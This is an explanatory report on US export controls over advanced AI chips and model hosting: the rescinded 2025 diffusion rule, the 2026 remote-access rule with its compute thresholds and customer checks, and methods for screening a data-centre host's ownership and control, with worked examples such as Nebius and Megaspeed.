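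The storage condition affected hosts most directly. A VEU could keep controlled weights in a favoured country. It could also keep them in a middle-group country if a company from a favoured country owned or operated the facility and the facility met the security conditions for the site, its software and its staff. An American cloud company's data centre in Brazil could have qualified, but a Brazilian company that owned and ran an equally secure data centre there would have needed special permission to hold the weights, even though it might have accumulated hundreds of thousands of chips as a national VEU.

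BIS was willing to trust some hosts with chips but not with weights, because it judged that even one theft of weights would be hard to contain. Customers in the middle group could still have used controlled models over the internet, because the rule did not restrict ordinary access to a model running elsewhere.

The phrase "owned or operated" allowed a building to qualify because an American company owned it, even if local staff ran it. The requirement that the chips' operator have its own approval would have narrowed this gap, but cleaners, electricians and guards may still work for another employer.

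### Securing the site and its staff

BIS required every VEU data centre to meet controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding security baseline for cloud services that handle its unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this each year, and only assessors that had already certified a cloud provider at that level qualified.

The physical requirements banned windows in the areas housing the servers. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site's perimeter had an intrusion-detection system with a response time of 15 minutes. The host needed ways to detect tampering with chips, and procedures to "address and prevent" their seizure. Supplement No. 10 did not explain how a company could prevent its own government from seizing the chips, which may be the hardest case.

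For controlled models, the host had to store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. This was a sensible protection against other customers on the same hardware, but the wording mentioned only storage and left unclear whether the chips running the model also had to be dedicated. The host also had to limit how quickly data could leave through any interface with access to the weights.

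Two conditions applied to chips outside the data centre. During shipping, the host and the chip supplier had to record who had custody, and the host had to report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. The host also had to clear and dispose of chips at the end of their life in a way that others could verify.

Staff vetting covered everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. Hosts were supposed to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or a D:5 country, or for an organisation on the American blacklists. Read literally, this would have included a former clerk for a Chinese city council. Former employees of other companies from those countries could qualify after additional checks on their continuing ties. The host also needed a programme to detect disloyal staff. These checks addressed a real danger, but they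 relied heavily on past employers, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit someone who had never worked for any of the listed organisations.

### Counting chips and keeping records

Every 1 February and 1 August, a VEU had to report the number and type of advanced chips at each facility, including those not yet installed, and account for any it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. The application rules added a second set of half-yearly reports, due in January and July, in which national VEUs also had to list their customers. If BIS had enforced both schedules, VEUs would have filed two overlapping inventories within about three weeks, twice a year.

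The host had to keep its records for five years, allow BIS to audit them and its facilities, and tell BIS whenever it failed a condition. BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide and refuse it further licences. The records, audits and reports would have given BIS much more information about a host after approval than a one-off inspection, although the host itself would have supplied much of it.

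### From publication to rescission

The Biden administration released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Companies would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, and with the security conditions for sites, software and staff from 15 January 2026.

Neither date had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would tell its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, and that it would formally rescind the rule and issue a replacement at some point, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

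The announcement did not remove the text from the regulations. All 19 conditions were still there in late August 2026, more than 15 months later, although BIS had promised not to enforce them. BIS's rule on remote access formally ended them, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explain. In the new rule, BIS wrote that the earlier rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA.

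Since 19 November 2026, no host has had to meet Supplement No. 10, and claiming to comply with it gives a host no legal status. Because BIS never enforced the conditions, there is no record of how many hosts could have met them or what it would have cost.

### The objections and the government's case

Chip makers and foreign governments objected mainly to the limits on quantity and the ranking of countries. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD warned that the restrictions could push countries towards Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily rely on the United States for the AI they wanted. Under the new administration, the Commerce Department said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and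 burdened companies.

The European Commission complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Only ten of the EU's 27 member states were in the favoured group. Poland, a NATO ally, was not, so a Polish company would have faced limits that a German competitor in the same single market would not. The Commission's spokesperson said EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

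BIS gave the best defence of the rule in its explanation, written before most of these complaints. It argued that there was some risk of theft or diversion even with an approved company in an allied country, and that Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It wanted to see where large clusters were going before they were built. It also pointed out that the limits were less rigid than they looked. A company outside the D:5 countries and Macau could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A government that gave suitable assurances could have its national limit doubled, and a company that accepted the security conditions could obtain far more chips as a VEU.

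This answers the claim that the rule shut most of the world out of AI, but not the complaint that it ranked countries. A Polish company with excellent security would still have faced lower limits than a German one, and could not have held controlled weights at a site it owned and ran. It also doesn't settle whether buyers would have turned to China, which depended on whether Chinese suppliers could deliver enough good chips. The companies that predicted this shift had a commercial interest in selling more of their own chips.

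The national caps and the security conditions did not have to go together. None of the objections ABC News reported was about assessors, dedicated storage or staff vetting. A developer can still write many of the security conditions into its contract with a host, including annual outside assessments and regular chip counts. It cannot cut off a host's supply of chips, as BIS can, so it would have to rely on its right to withhold payment or move its models elsewhere.

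## What United States export law now requires of hosts

Under current US export law, a host's customers, owner and location matter far more than its guards or software. The BIS rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, replaced the 19 conditions of the 2025 test with licence requirements for advanced chips. One requirement applies worldwide and depends on who uses a data centre's computing power, while another applies in five countries and depends mainly on who receives the chips. BIS wrote a separate provision for the United Arab Emirates.

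This is an interim final rule, so companies must comply with it while BIS collects comments. Morrison Foerster gives the comment deadline as 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change details that matter to hosts. BIS calls AI "super intelligence" throughout the rule, following a presidential order, but it did not change the technical definitions of controlled chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

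### The control on data centres

The worldwide requirement, in section 744.24 of the export regulations, covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company needs a licence for any of these if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. The requirement also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. The usual licence exceptions do not apply unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS will consider each application case by case, according to National Law Review.

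BIS had already issued guidance on subsidiaries on 31 May 2026. The November rule applies the ultimate-parent test to rented computing power as well as to chips.

Section 744.24 covers data centres in every foreign country, including America's closest allies, and WilmerHale finds no exception for centres that American companies run abroad. But chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the text does not cover computing power rented from a site there. If a Beijing company rented 1,000 H100s in Norway, it would bring the Norwegian site under the control, but section 744.24 would not apply if it rented them in Virginia. This is odd, because the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to stop such companies from training and running models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation, and a model trained in Virginia could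 do so just as well.

### How many chips reach the threshold

A data centre crosses the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP when it gives restricted companies access to 758 H100s, each of which has a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 times 8). Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 36,000 and the threshold is 334 chips. BIS did not publish these chip counts, which are calculated here from the TPP threshold.

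National Law Review made estimates of this kind for several products, using the manufacturers' claims about speed.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
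| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four or five racks of current equipment are a very small part of a frontier data centre. Sustaining 400 trillion operations a second each, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which the 2025 rule began to control a model. With access at this level, a restricted company could run or fine-tune an existing model but could not train a frontier model in a useful time. The 2025 rule would have let a company import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

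A low threshold makes the licence requirement harder to evade. If the threshold were 30,000 H100s, a company could rent 29,000 from one host and train a frontier model without any host needing a licence. Under the present threshold, it would have to spread the same work over about 40 unconnected hosts, which is close to useless for training because the chips have to work as one machine. However, the low threshold also means that hosts and suppliers must investigate many customers who could never train such a model.

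TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer with access to 800 H100s for one afternoon appears to exceed it, while a customer that uses 700 all year does not. A host that rents chips by the hour therefore needs to know the largest number its restricted customers can use at once.

Splitting those chips between sites does not necessarily keep an operator under the threshold, because BIS adds up the computing power available through linked data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so an operator that ran 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Stockholm as one pool for a Chinese customer would exceed the threshold, with about 12.7 million TPP in total.

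An operator might use 400 chips to serve one restricted customer and another 400 to serve an unrelated one. BIS does not clearly resolve whether the operator must add them together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A cautious operator will do so. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest, which would at least make the total easier to calculate.

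### The customers behind the customer

A host also has to find out what its customers do with the computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS extends the control to data centres whose customers are unrestricted but train models for a restricted company, take part in training them, or provide models to it. Suppose a Dutch software company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a client in Shanghai. The Norwegian host has no Chinese customer, but a supplier that knew about the client would need a licence to send the host more chips.

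The reference to providing models could affect frontier developers directly. A developer may use tens of thousands of rented chips to answer questions from millions of users, and some of its business customers may have a parent in China. The same chip may serve one of these customers and then a Canadian hospital, so it is hard to say how many chips the host should count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects hosts to need more information about their customers' customers, and perhaps new contract terms that entitle them to it. An American developer screening a host should therefore expect the host to ask about the developer's own sales.

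Chip suppliers cannot protect themselves by not asking about prohibited uses, because knowledge in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects a supplier to obtain enough information about a foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks, and to be able to hand it over. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

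The presumption applies whatever the host's reason for not naming its customers, even if it has promised them confidentiality or a local privacy law forbids disclosure. A host bound in either way will need its customers' consent, or other evidence that satisfies the supplier, before it can buy more chips.

An earlier BIS rule, issued in January 2026, allowed certain chip exports to China on conditions that included screening by the recipient to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule makes similar checks relevant to foreign data centres that have no Chinese owner and may have no Chinese customers.

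BIS expects these checks to look past the customer's headquarters and identify any direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone from Macau or a D:5 country, partly to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. This has created doubt about who counts as a restricted customer. For example, a Chinese investor with 30% of a Singapore company's shares may control the company without being its ultimate parent in the ordinary sense. WilmerHale describes the licence trigger in terms of headquarters and ultimate parents, which would seem to exclude this company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the trigger covers companies that restricted persons own or control, which would include this one. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's note on the checks appears to widen the meaning of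 ultimate parent to include control. A host with such a customer should get an answer from BIS before supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP.

BIS exempts computing power used for commercial recommender systems, which rank products in online shops or choose the next video on social media, because it considers them a smaller threat to national security. The data centre's supplier must report the arrangement, and the system must have been designed and used exclusively for this purpose. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exemption does not cover systems that include generative models. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s abroad to decide which shoes to show each shopper, but it would lose the exemption if the same system also wrote the shoes' descriptions.

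### Chips that are already installed

A host can come under section 744.24 long after its chips arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if nobody moves the chips. A Norwegian host might install 10,000 H100s for European customers without needing a licence, then agree two years later to rent 1,000 of them to a company with a parent in Beijing. It would need a licence before that rental began, even if it had bought the chips from another data centre and played no part in exporting them from the United States.

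According to Jones Day, a supplier that ships chips without needing a licence must tell the recipient that a later restricted use will require one, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain it. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the duty. American export law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but BIS does not allow a company to rely on that exemption if it knows the chips are meant for a restricted use.

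A data centre that supplied a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies before the BIS rule appeared must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. A host could therefore apply promptly and still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide.

BIS did not define a significant volume, although WilmerHale thinks it appears to have the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in mind. It also did not say which prohibition the licence would lift, warning only that a host without one would "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that depends on buying each new generation of chips. The only other relief is for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect. Suppliers could complete these under the old rules within 30 days.

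A host below the threshold may still be affected by an older control that BIS has reinterpreted. Since 2023, section 744.23 of the regulations has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now maintains that this wording always covered such an entity remotely using more than half of a data centre's computing power. For example, if a data centre with 500 H100s rents 300 of them to a Beijing company, the customer has only about 4.7 million TPP but uses 60% of the total. On BIS's reading, an export for that arrangement needed a licence, even in 2023.

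BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments significant but contestable. Anyone choosing a host should ask about both its past and present customers, because an arrangement that seemed lawful at the time could now lead to an investigation.

### The five countries

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It considers buyers there more likely than normal to divert chips to prohibited users. This requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the data centre has no customers from a D:5 country. Older licence requirements for several other groups of countries remain in place.

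Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, each report must identify the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional users. It must also list the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due on the first business day of the following month.

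An American cloud company could install 50,000 chips at its own site in Johor, Malaysia, without this licence, as long as its supplier filed the reports. A German cloud company installing the same chips next door would generally need a licence, even though Germany was in the favoured group in 2025. BIS would consider its application case by case, taking into account factors largely outside the company's control: American security and foreign policy, the quality of the destination's export controls and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

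The exemption is less certain for an American developer that wants to rent from a Malaysian host. It applies when the company that finally receives the chips, or their end user, is American. A Malaysian host would normally take delivery of the chips and rent them out, so the parties would have to establish whether the developer counts as the end user. If it does not, the host will need a licence even if the developer is its only customer. It makes sense to settle this before signing a contract that commits the developer to pay for the capacity.

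The case for favouring American companies is that the United States can demand their records and punish them more easily than it can foreign companies. But American ownership does not prevent local staff from removing or selling chips. The monthly reports show BIS what suppliers delivered, but it would still need inspections or later counts to find out whether the chips had stayed in place. The worldwide control also still applies under the exemption, so the American company in Johor would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese group.

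The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could change the list of countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add to it after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened import restrictions, further chip licensing and a lower status in its export rules for governments that tolerate evasion. A site that needs no licence for its first delivery of chips may therefore need one for a later delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the president has also discussed possible restrictions on American companies operating data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether this will become policy.

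### Whether BIS may regulate a computing service

For years, BIS told companies that its export controls did not cover renting out computing power. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014. According to WilmerHale, BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing power sends its customer no goods, software or technology. A customer in China who rents a chip in Malaysia sends it data and receives results, but the chip stays in Malaysia.

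BIS now calls the control on data centres "a logical extension of existing controls". Companies from restricted countries already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, and in BIS's view they should not be able to get the same computing power over a network. BIS relies on its legal authority over the chips, which remain subject to American export rules after they leave the United States. It treats their use for a restricted customer as a new transfer. On this argument, the control limits what a host may do with a controlled product and affects a service only as a result.

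WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, authorizes every part of the rule. It points to BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, which suggests that BIS lacked that power. The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026. BIS could reply that agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power to avoid lawsuits, but its earlier opinions make that reply harder to believe.

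Agencies also seem to have disagreed over whether to issue the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign of such disagreement.

BIS's position is strongest for chips that have not yet left the supplier. Export authorities commonly refuse a sale because of what the buyer will do with the goods, and they can treat a plan to serve a restricted customer the same way. The position is weaker for a host that already has the chips and signs a new customer, because nothing is shipped and BIS earlier advised that this kind of service was not controlled.

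The claim that some of these arrangements were already illegal is the hardest to defend. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, as National Law Review observes, and according to two published opinions, such services were outside the regulations. Companies therefore had good reason to believe they needed no licence.

A host would still be unwise to ignore the rule in the hope that a court will narrow it. Even if the host won the argument about services, it might be unable to obtain new chips, because BIS controls the licences for many of them and can put foreign companies on the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get permission to deal with them.

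### Model weights and the directive to Anthropic

BIS removed its general control on model weights while tightening control over computing power. The November rule deleted ECCN 4E091, the listing for the most advanced unpublished models, along with BIS's claim to authority over models that foreign developers train on American chips. An American developer storing its weights with a host in Poland no longer has to check whether the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It still has to check whether the host is blacklisted or likely to use the model for a prohibited purpose.

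Chips now face stricter general controls than the models that run on them. A Malaysian host may need a licence to receive a server, but no standing listing requires a developer to get a licence before copying its newest model onto it. This reverses BIS's approach in 2025, when it was willing to trust some foreign hosts with chips but not weights.

The government can still restrict a particular model through its developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving two of its models to any foreign person. This reached much further than the control on data centres, which concerns companies from Macau and the D:5 countries, because "any foreign person" includes people and companies from every ally, including Britain and Canada.

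In American export law, a foreign person can also be someone who lives and works in the United States, because the term generally covers individuals who are not US citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees. A Canadian engineer on a temporary work visa in San Francisco would count. Under a requirement like the one in June, Anthropic would need a licence before giving that engineer a copy of either model, even if the copy never left the building. A host in Virginia would have to consider the status of any technician who could access the weights, even if its site, owner and customer were all American.

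A Norwegian company is a foreign person, so Anthropic would need a licence before giving it the weights to run on its servers. If Anthropic owned the servers in Norway and allowed only American staff to reach them, it could argue that no foreign person had received the model. That argument might not be enough, because American law also treats sending controlled technology out of the country as an export. Users abroad who only send questions to the model never receive the weights, so the effect on them would depend on whether the directive covered access to the model as well as copies of it.

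Deleting ECCN 4E091 does not by itself cancel a requirement that the government has placed on one company. Before accepting either model, a host should ask Anthropic whether the June directive still applies and, if so, see the licence and any conditions on staff or location. Asking other developers whether a directive covers their newest models is also sensible, because an individual directive may not appear in the published regulations. Section 744.24 gives BIS a similar power over chips, allowing it to inform a single company that it needs a licence to send specified items to a particular person or destination, even if other suppliers do not.

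## Tracing who owns and controls a host

A screener cannot tell from a data centre's name or address who can give orders to its staff. How American export law treats a company depends mostly on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A developer choosing a host needs to look beyond the parent, because a shareholder, a lender or a large customer may also be able to direct the host.

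### From the contract to the ultimate parent

The first step is to identify the legal entity behind each layer of hosting. Under one brand, separate companies with different owners may sign the contract, own the chips, lease the building and employ the engineers. Greenberg Traurig advises data-centre operators to review the ownership of everyone in the supply chain and project team. Developers need the same information, since a leasing company that owns the chips may be able to repossess them.

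The screener then traces each entity's ownership upwards until reaching individuals, a government or a listed company that no shareholder dominates. Company registers and stock-exchange filings provide some of this information, but where registers are closed, the host has to supply the documents. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) argues that exporters cannot apply an ownership test without tracing a company to its ultimate beneficial owners, the people at the end of the ownership chain. Funds need particular care because the investors supply the money but the manager usually votes the shares.

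A host's refusal to reveal its ultimate parent is itself a warning sign. BIS listed such refusals as a red flag in May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), which also warns that a customer's signed statement cannot by itself outweigh other evidence. A screener should therefore ask for the share register as well as a signed statement.

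### Control without a majority

Some shares carry more votes than others. If a founder owns 15% of a company through shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote, the founder has about 64% of the votes. A special share, sometimes called a golden share, can give its holder a veto over a merger or a change of owner even if the share is worth almost nothing.

Investors with small stakes often negotiate the right to appoint a director or block the annual budget. Lenders can have similar powers. A neocloud that borrows to buy chips may need its bank's consent before it borrows more or replaces its chief executive, and if it misses a payment the bank may be able to take the chips.

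Some influence doesn't appear in any ownership document. A host that earns 80% of its revenue from one customer will find it hard to refuse that customer's requests. A few engineers may hold the administrator passwords, so the screener needs to know who employs them and where they live. In each case, it helps to ask what the customer or engineer could make the host do, and whether anyone else would have to agree.

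### Checking the names against lists

The screener next compares every name with the US government's lists. The American chip makers' trade association counted more than 3,000 parties on the Entity List, 400 on a list of military end users and more than 13,000 on the Treasury's list of sanctioned parties (SIA, 2025).

Checking names alone can miss subsidiaries. BIS traditionally did not extend a listing to a legally separate subsidiary. In September 2025 it adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends listings to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The Treasury's older 50 percent rule still applies to companies owned by people and organisations whose assets it has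 blocked.

Both rules add listed parties' stakes together, so two that own 30% and 20% of a company jointly reach the 50% threshold. When the BIS rule returns, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a company but cannot establish how much will have to resolve the doubt or get a licence, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile. One gap in the rule is that an owner that meets the definition of a military end user but is not named on the list does not count towards the 50%, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*.

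### One host and three answers

Suppose a neocloud called Halden Compute is based in Oslo. A Singapore fund owns 60% of it, its founders own 25%, and a Chinese state investor owns 15%. The state investor also owns 40% of the fund, but an independent firm in Singapore manages the fund and votes its shares. A bank in Shanghai has lent Halden $800 million. Under the loan, the bank can veto the choice of chief executive, and it can take the chips if Halden defaults.

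The screener finds the state investor's total economic stake by multiplying the percentages along each ownership chain and adding the results. The stake through the fund is 40% of 60%, or 24%. With the direct 15%, the total is 39%.

On a headquarters test, Halden probably passes. It is in Norway, and the fund and its manager are in Singapore.

Halden passes the 50 percent test even if the state investor is on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule is in force. BIS modelled its test on the Treasury's, which counts an indirect stake only if listed parties own at least half of the company in between. The state investor owns 40% of the fund, so only its direct 15% stake in Halden counts.

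Now suppose the state investor increases its share of the fund to 50%. The fund becomes a covered affiliate, so its whole 60% stake in Halden counts. Together with the investor's direct 15%, that makes 75%, and Halden fails. A screener who only multiplied the stakes would get 45% and pass Halden.

A control test gives a different result from the start, because the bank, which owns no shares, could choose who runs Halden by vetoing every other candidate.

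| Test | State investor owns 40% of the fund | State investor owns 50% of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Passes | Probably passes, if the Singapore manager still votes the shares |
| 50 percent, if the investor is listed | Passes, with 15% counted | Fails, with 75% counted |
| Control by any means | Fails because of the loan | Fails because of the loan |

The results can also be reversed. If a Beijing company bought the fund's entire 60%, Halden would fail the headquarters test, but it would pass the 50 percent test if the buyer was not on any list.

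Anthropic has its own ownership test, but for customers rather than hosts. In September 2025 it barred companies that are subject to control from places where it does not sell its products, such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. One reason it gave was that governments there can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Halden would stay below the 50% line in both versions of the example, but Anthropic could still refuse it as a customer on the broader ground of control. A host that stores the weights is more dangerous than a customer who only sends questions to the model, so it would be odd for a developer to screen its hosts less strictly.

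### The FOCI test and its remedies

The American government has long assessed companies that handle its classified information for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its decisions in a way that could expose that information or disrupt classified work, even if nobody has used that power.

Companies have to disclose on a standard questionnaire any foreign holdings of 5% or more in any class of shares, foreign directors, debts to foreign lenders, and any single foreign source that provides at least 5% of revenue, among other facts. No percentage decides the result. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the process for most contractors, then considers the foreign government's record of espionage and the sensitivity of the work. If the risk is manageable, the agency requires a remedy that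 matches the foreign owner's power.

| Remedy | When the government uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder cannot appoint a director | The board formally excludes the shareholder from classified information |
| Security control agreement | The shareholder can appoint a director but does not control the company | Security-cleared American directors and managers oversee security |
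| Special security agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | Independent American directors outnumber the owner's; the most secret work may need further approval |
| Proxy agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | Independent Americans vote the owner's shares and run the company; the owner keeps a say in a few matters, such as a sale or merger |

No law requires these remedies just because a host stores a model's weights, but a developer can put similar terms in its contract. It could ask Halden to exclude anyone the state investor appoints to the board from decisions about security staff or access to the servers. That wouldn't limit the bank's powers, so Halden would also have to refinance the loan, or persuade the bank to give up its veto and let the developer erase its weights before anyone takes the chips.

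A private agreement modeled on a FOCI agreement is also weaker, because a developer can usually only sue or leave if the host breaks it. A contractor that breaks a FOCI agreement may lose its clearance and its government work. A proxy board controls the company's formal decisions, but that may not stop a foreign government from pressuring an engineer.

The screener can then refuse the host, require changes or accept it as it is. Refusal makes sense if nobody can establish who controls the host, or if a hostile owner would keep a power that no agreement can remove. If the influence comes from a board seat or a loan, the developer can insist on changes before it sends any weights. For a small, passive holding, it may be enough to require the host to report any increase. The host should also have to report new owners, directors and lenders, since any of them could change the outcome of the screening.

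### When governments review the investment

Governments sometimes examine the owner too. CFIUS, the American investment-review committee, can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business, however small the stake. Under its rules, control can come from board seats, special shares or contracts. This power does not cover a purely passive stake of 10% or less.

CFIUS can also review smaller investments in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to important technical information or a say in certain decisions. Only some data centres fall into these groups. Those located with the landing stations of undersea cables count as critical infrastructure, and others may qualify because of the personal data they hold. Owning advanced chips does not by itself make a data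 centre a developer of critical technology. According to PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), which summarises a Morgan Lewis analysis, CFIUS is particularly likely to scrutinise data centres with advanced computing technology or large stores of sensitive data.

Most notifications are voluntary, but notification is mandatory when a foreign investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a business of these kinds and a single foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor. If the investor is a fund, the 49% refers to the government's share of the general partner, the company that manages the fund, so a state could supply most of the fund's money without triggering this requirement. Notification is also mandatory for some investments in businesses that develop critical technology.

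The US government can undo a deal even if nobody reported it for review. In 2022 MineOne, a British Virgin Islands company with Chinese majority owners, bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and installed cryptocurrency-mining computers there. In May 2024 President Biden ordered it to remove the equipment and sell the land. The computers were not for AI, but the case shows that what is near a site can matter as much as what its computers do.

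Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 sets clearer thresholds. In certain sensitive sectors, a buyer, whether British or foreign, must get approval before its shares or votes in a company rise above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more. It also needs approval to acquire voting rights that let it pass or block any class of company resolution. A deal completed without the required approval is void.

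The Act took effect in 2022 with 17 sensitive sectors, including AI and data infrastructure. The data infrastructure category mainly covered companies serving certain public bodies. In 2025 the government consulted on extending it to more data centres, so a buyer has to check the current definition. Ministers can still call in a deal below the thresholds or in another sector if it gives the buyer material influence over a company's policy. If Halden were British, the state investor's direct 15% stake would not require notification, but ministers could examine it together with any board seat.

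Both systems review particular deals, not whether a host is suitable for a particular model, and CFIUS has little authority over a host with no American business or property. A developer using a Norwegian host owned by a Singapore fund has to do most of the vetting itself.

### Nebius and a change of ownership

Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, used to be part of Yandex, which ran Russia's largest search engine. Yandex's parent was a Dutch company listed on Nasdaq, but most of its business was in Russia. The parent was also subject to control by organizations that didn't own a majority of it. From 2009, Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank, held a special share that let it block the sale of a large stake, and a foundation later took over that role with wider powers.

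In July 2024, more than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Dutch parent finished selling its Russian businesses to a group of Russian buyers for about $5 billion. It kept several businesses outside Russia, including a data centre in Finland, and renamed itself Nebius. Its shares resumed trading on Nasdaq that October.

The sale changed the result of a headquarters test, which matters because Russia is a D:5 country. For a control test, the screener also has to look at what Nebius brought with it from Yandex. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of Yandex, runs Nebius and holds shares with extra votes, so his voting power is larger than his economic stake. The European Union sanctioned him in 2022 and removed him from its list in March 2024, after he publicly condemned the war. Many of Nebius' engineers had also worked for Yandex. None of this shows Russian influence, but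 a developer could reasonably ask whether any former colleague in Russia still had passwords, and whether Nebius still depended on Yandex's software or support.

The case for accepting Nebius is that it sold its Russian businesses outright and, as a listed company, has to disclose its main shareholders. Microsoft and Meta have since signed large contracts with it, but this is weaker evidence because they may have given it less sensitive work or set conditions that outsiders can't see. A rule that permanently excluded any company with a Russian past would give owners no reason to cut ties with Russia.

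### Megaspeed and a disputed chain

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is harder to assess. Company filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) list Swiftdata, another Singapore company, as its sole owner and the same two Singapore citizens as the only officers of both companies. A screener who stopped at Swiftdata would conclude that Megaspeed was Singaporean.

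Until March 2023, Megaspeed was called 7Road International. A New York Times investigation, cited in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traced its origins to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. A former Chinese parent would not prove that Megaspeed has one now, so the next step would be to find out who owns Swiftdata.

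In 2024, Megaspeed's assets grew to $3 billion from $33 million the year before, yet its cash-flow statement shows less than $1 million spent on investments. Leases, unpaid bills or advances from customers could explain the difference, and any of these might give another company influence over Megaspeed.

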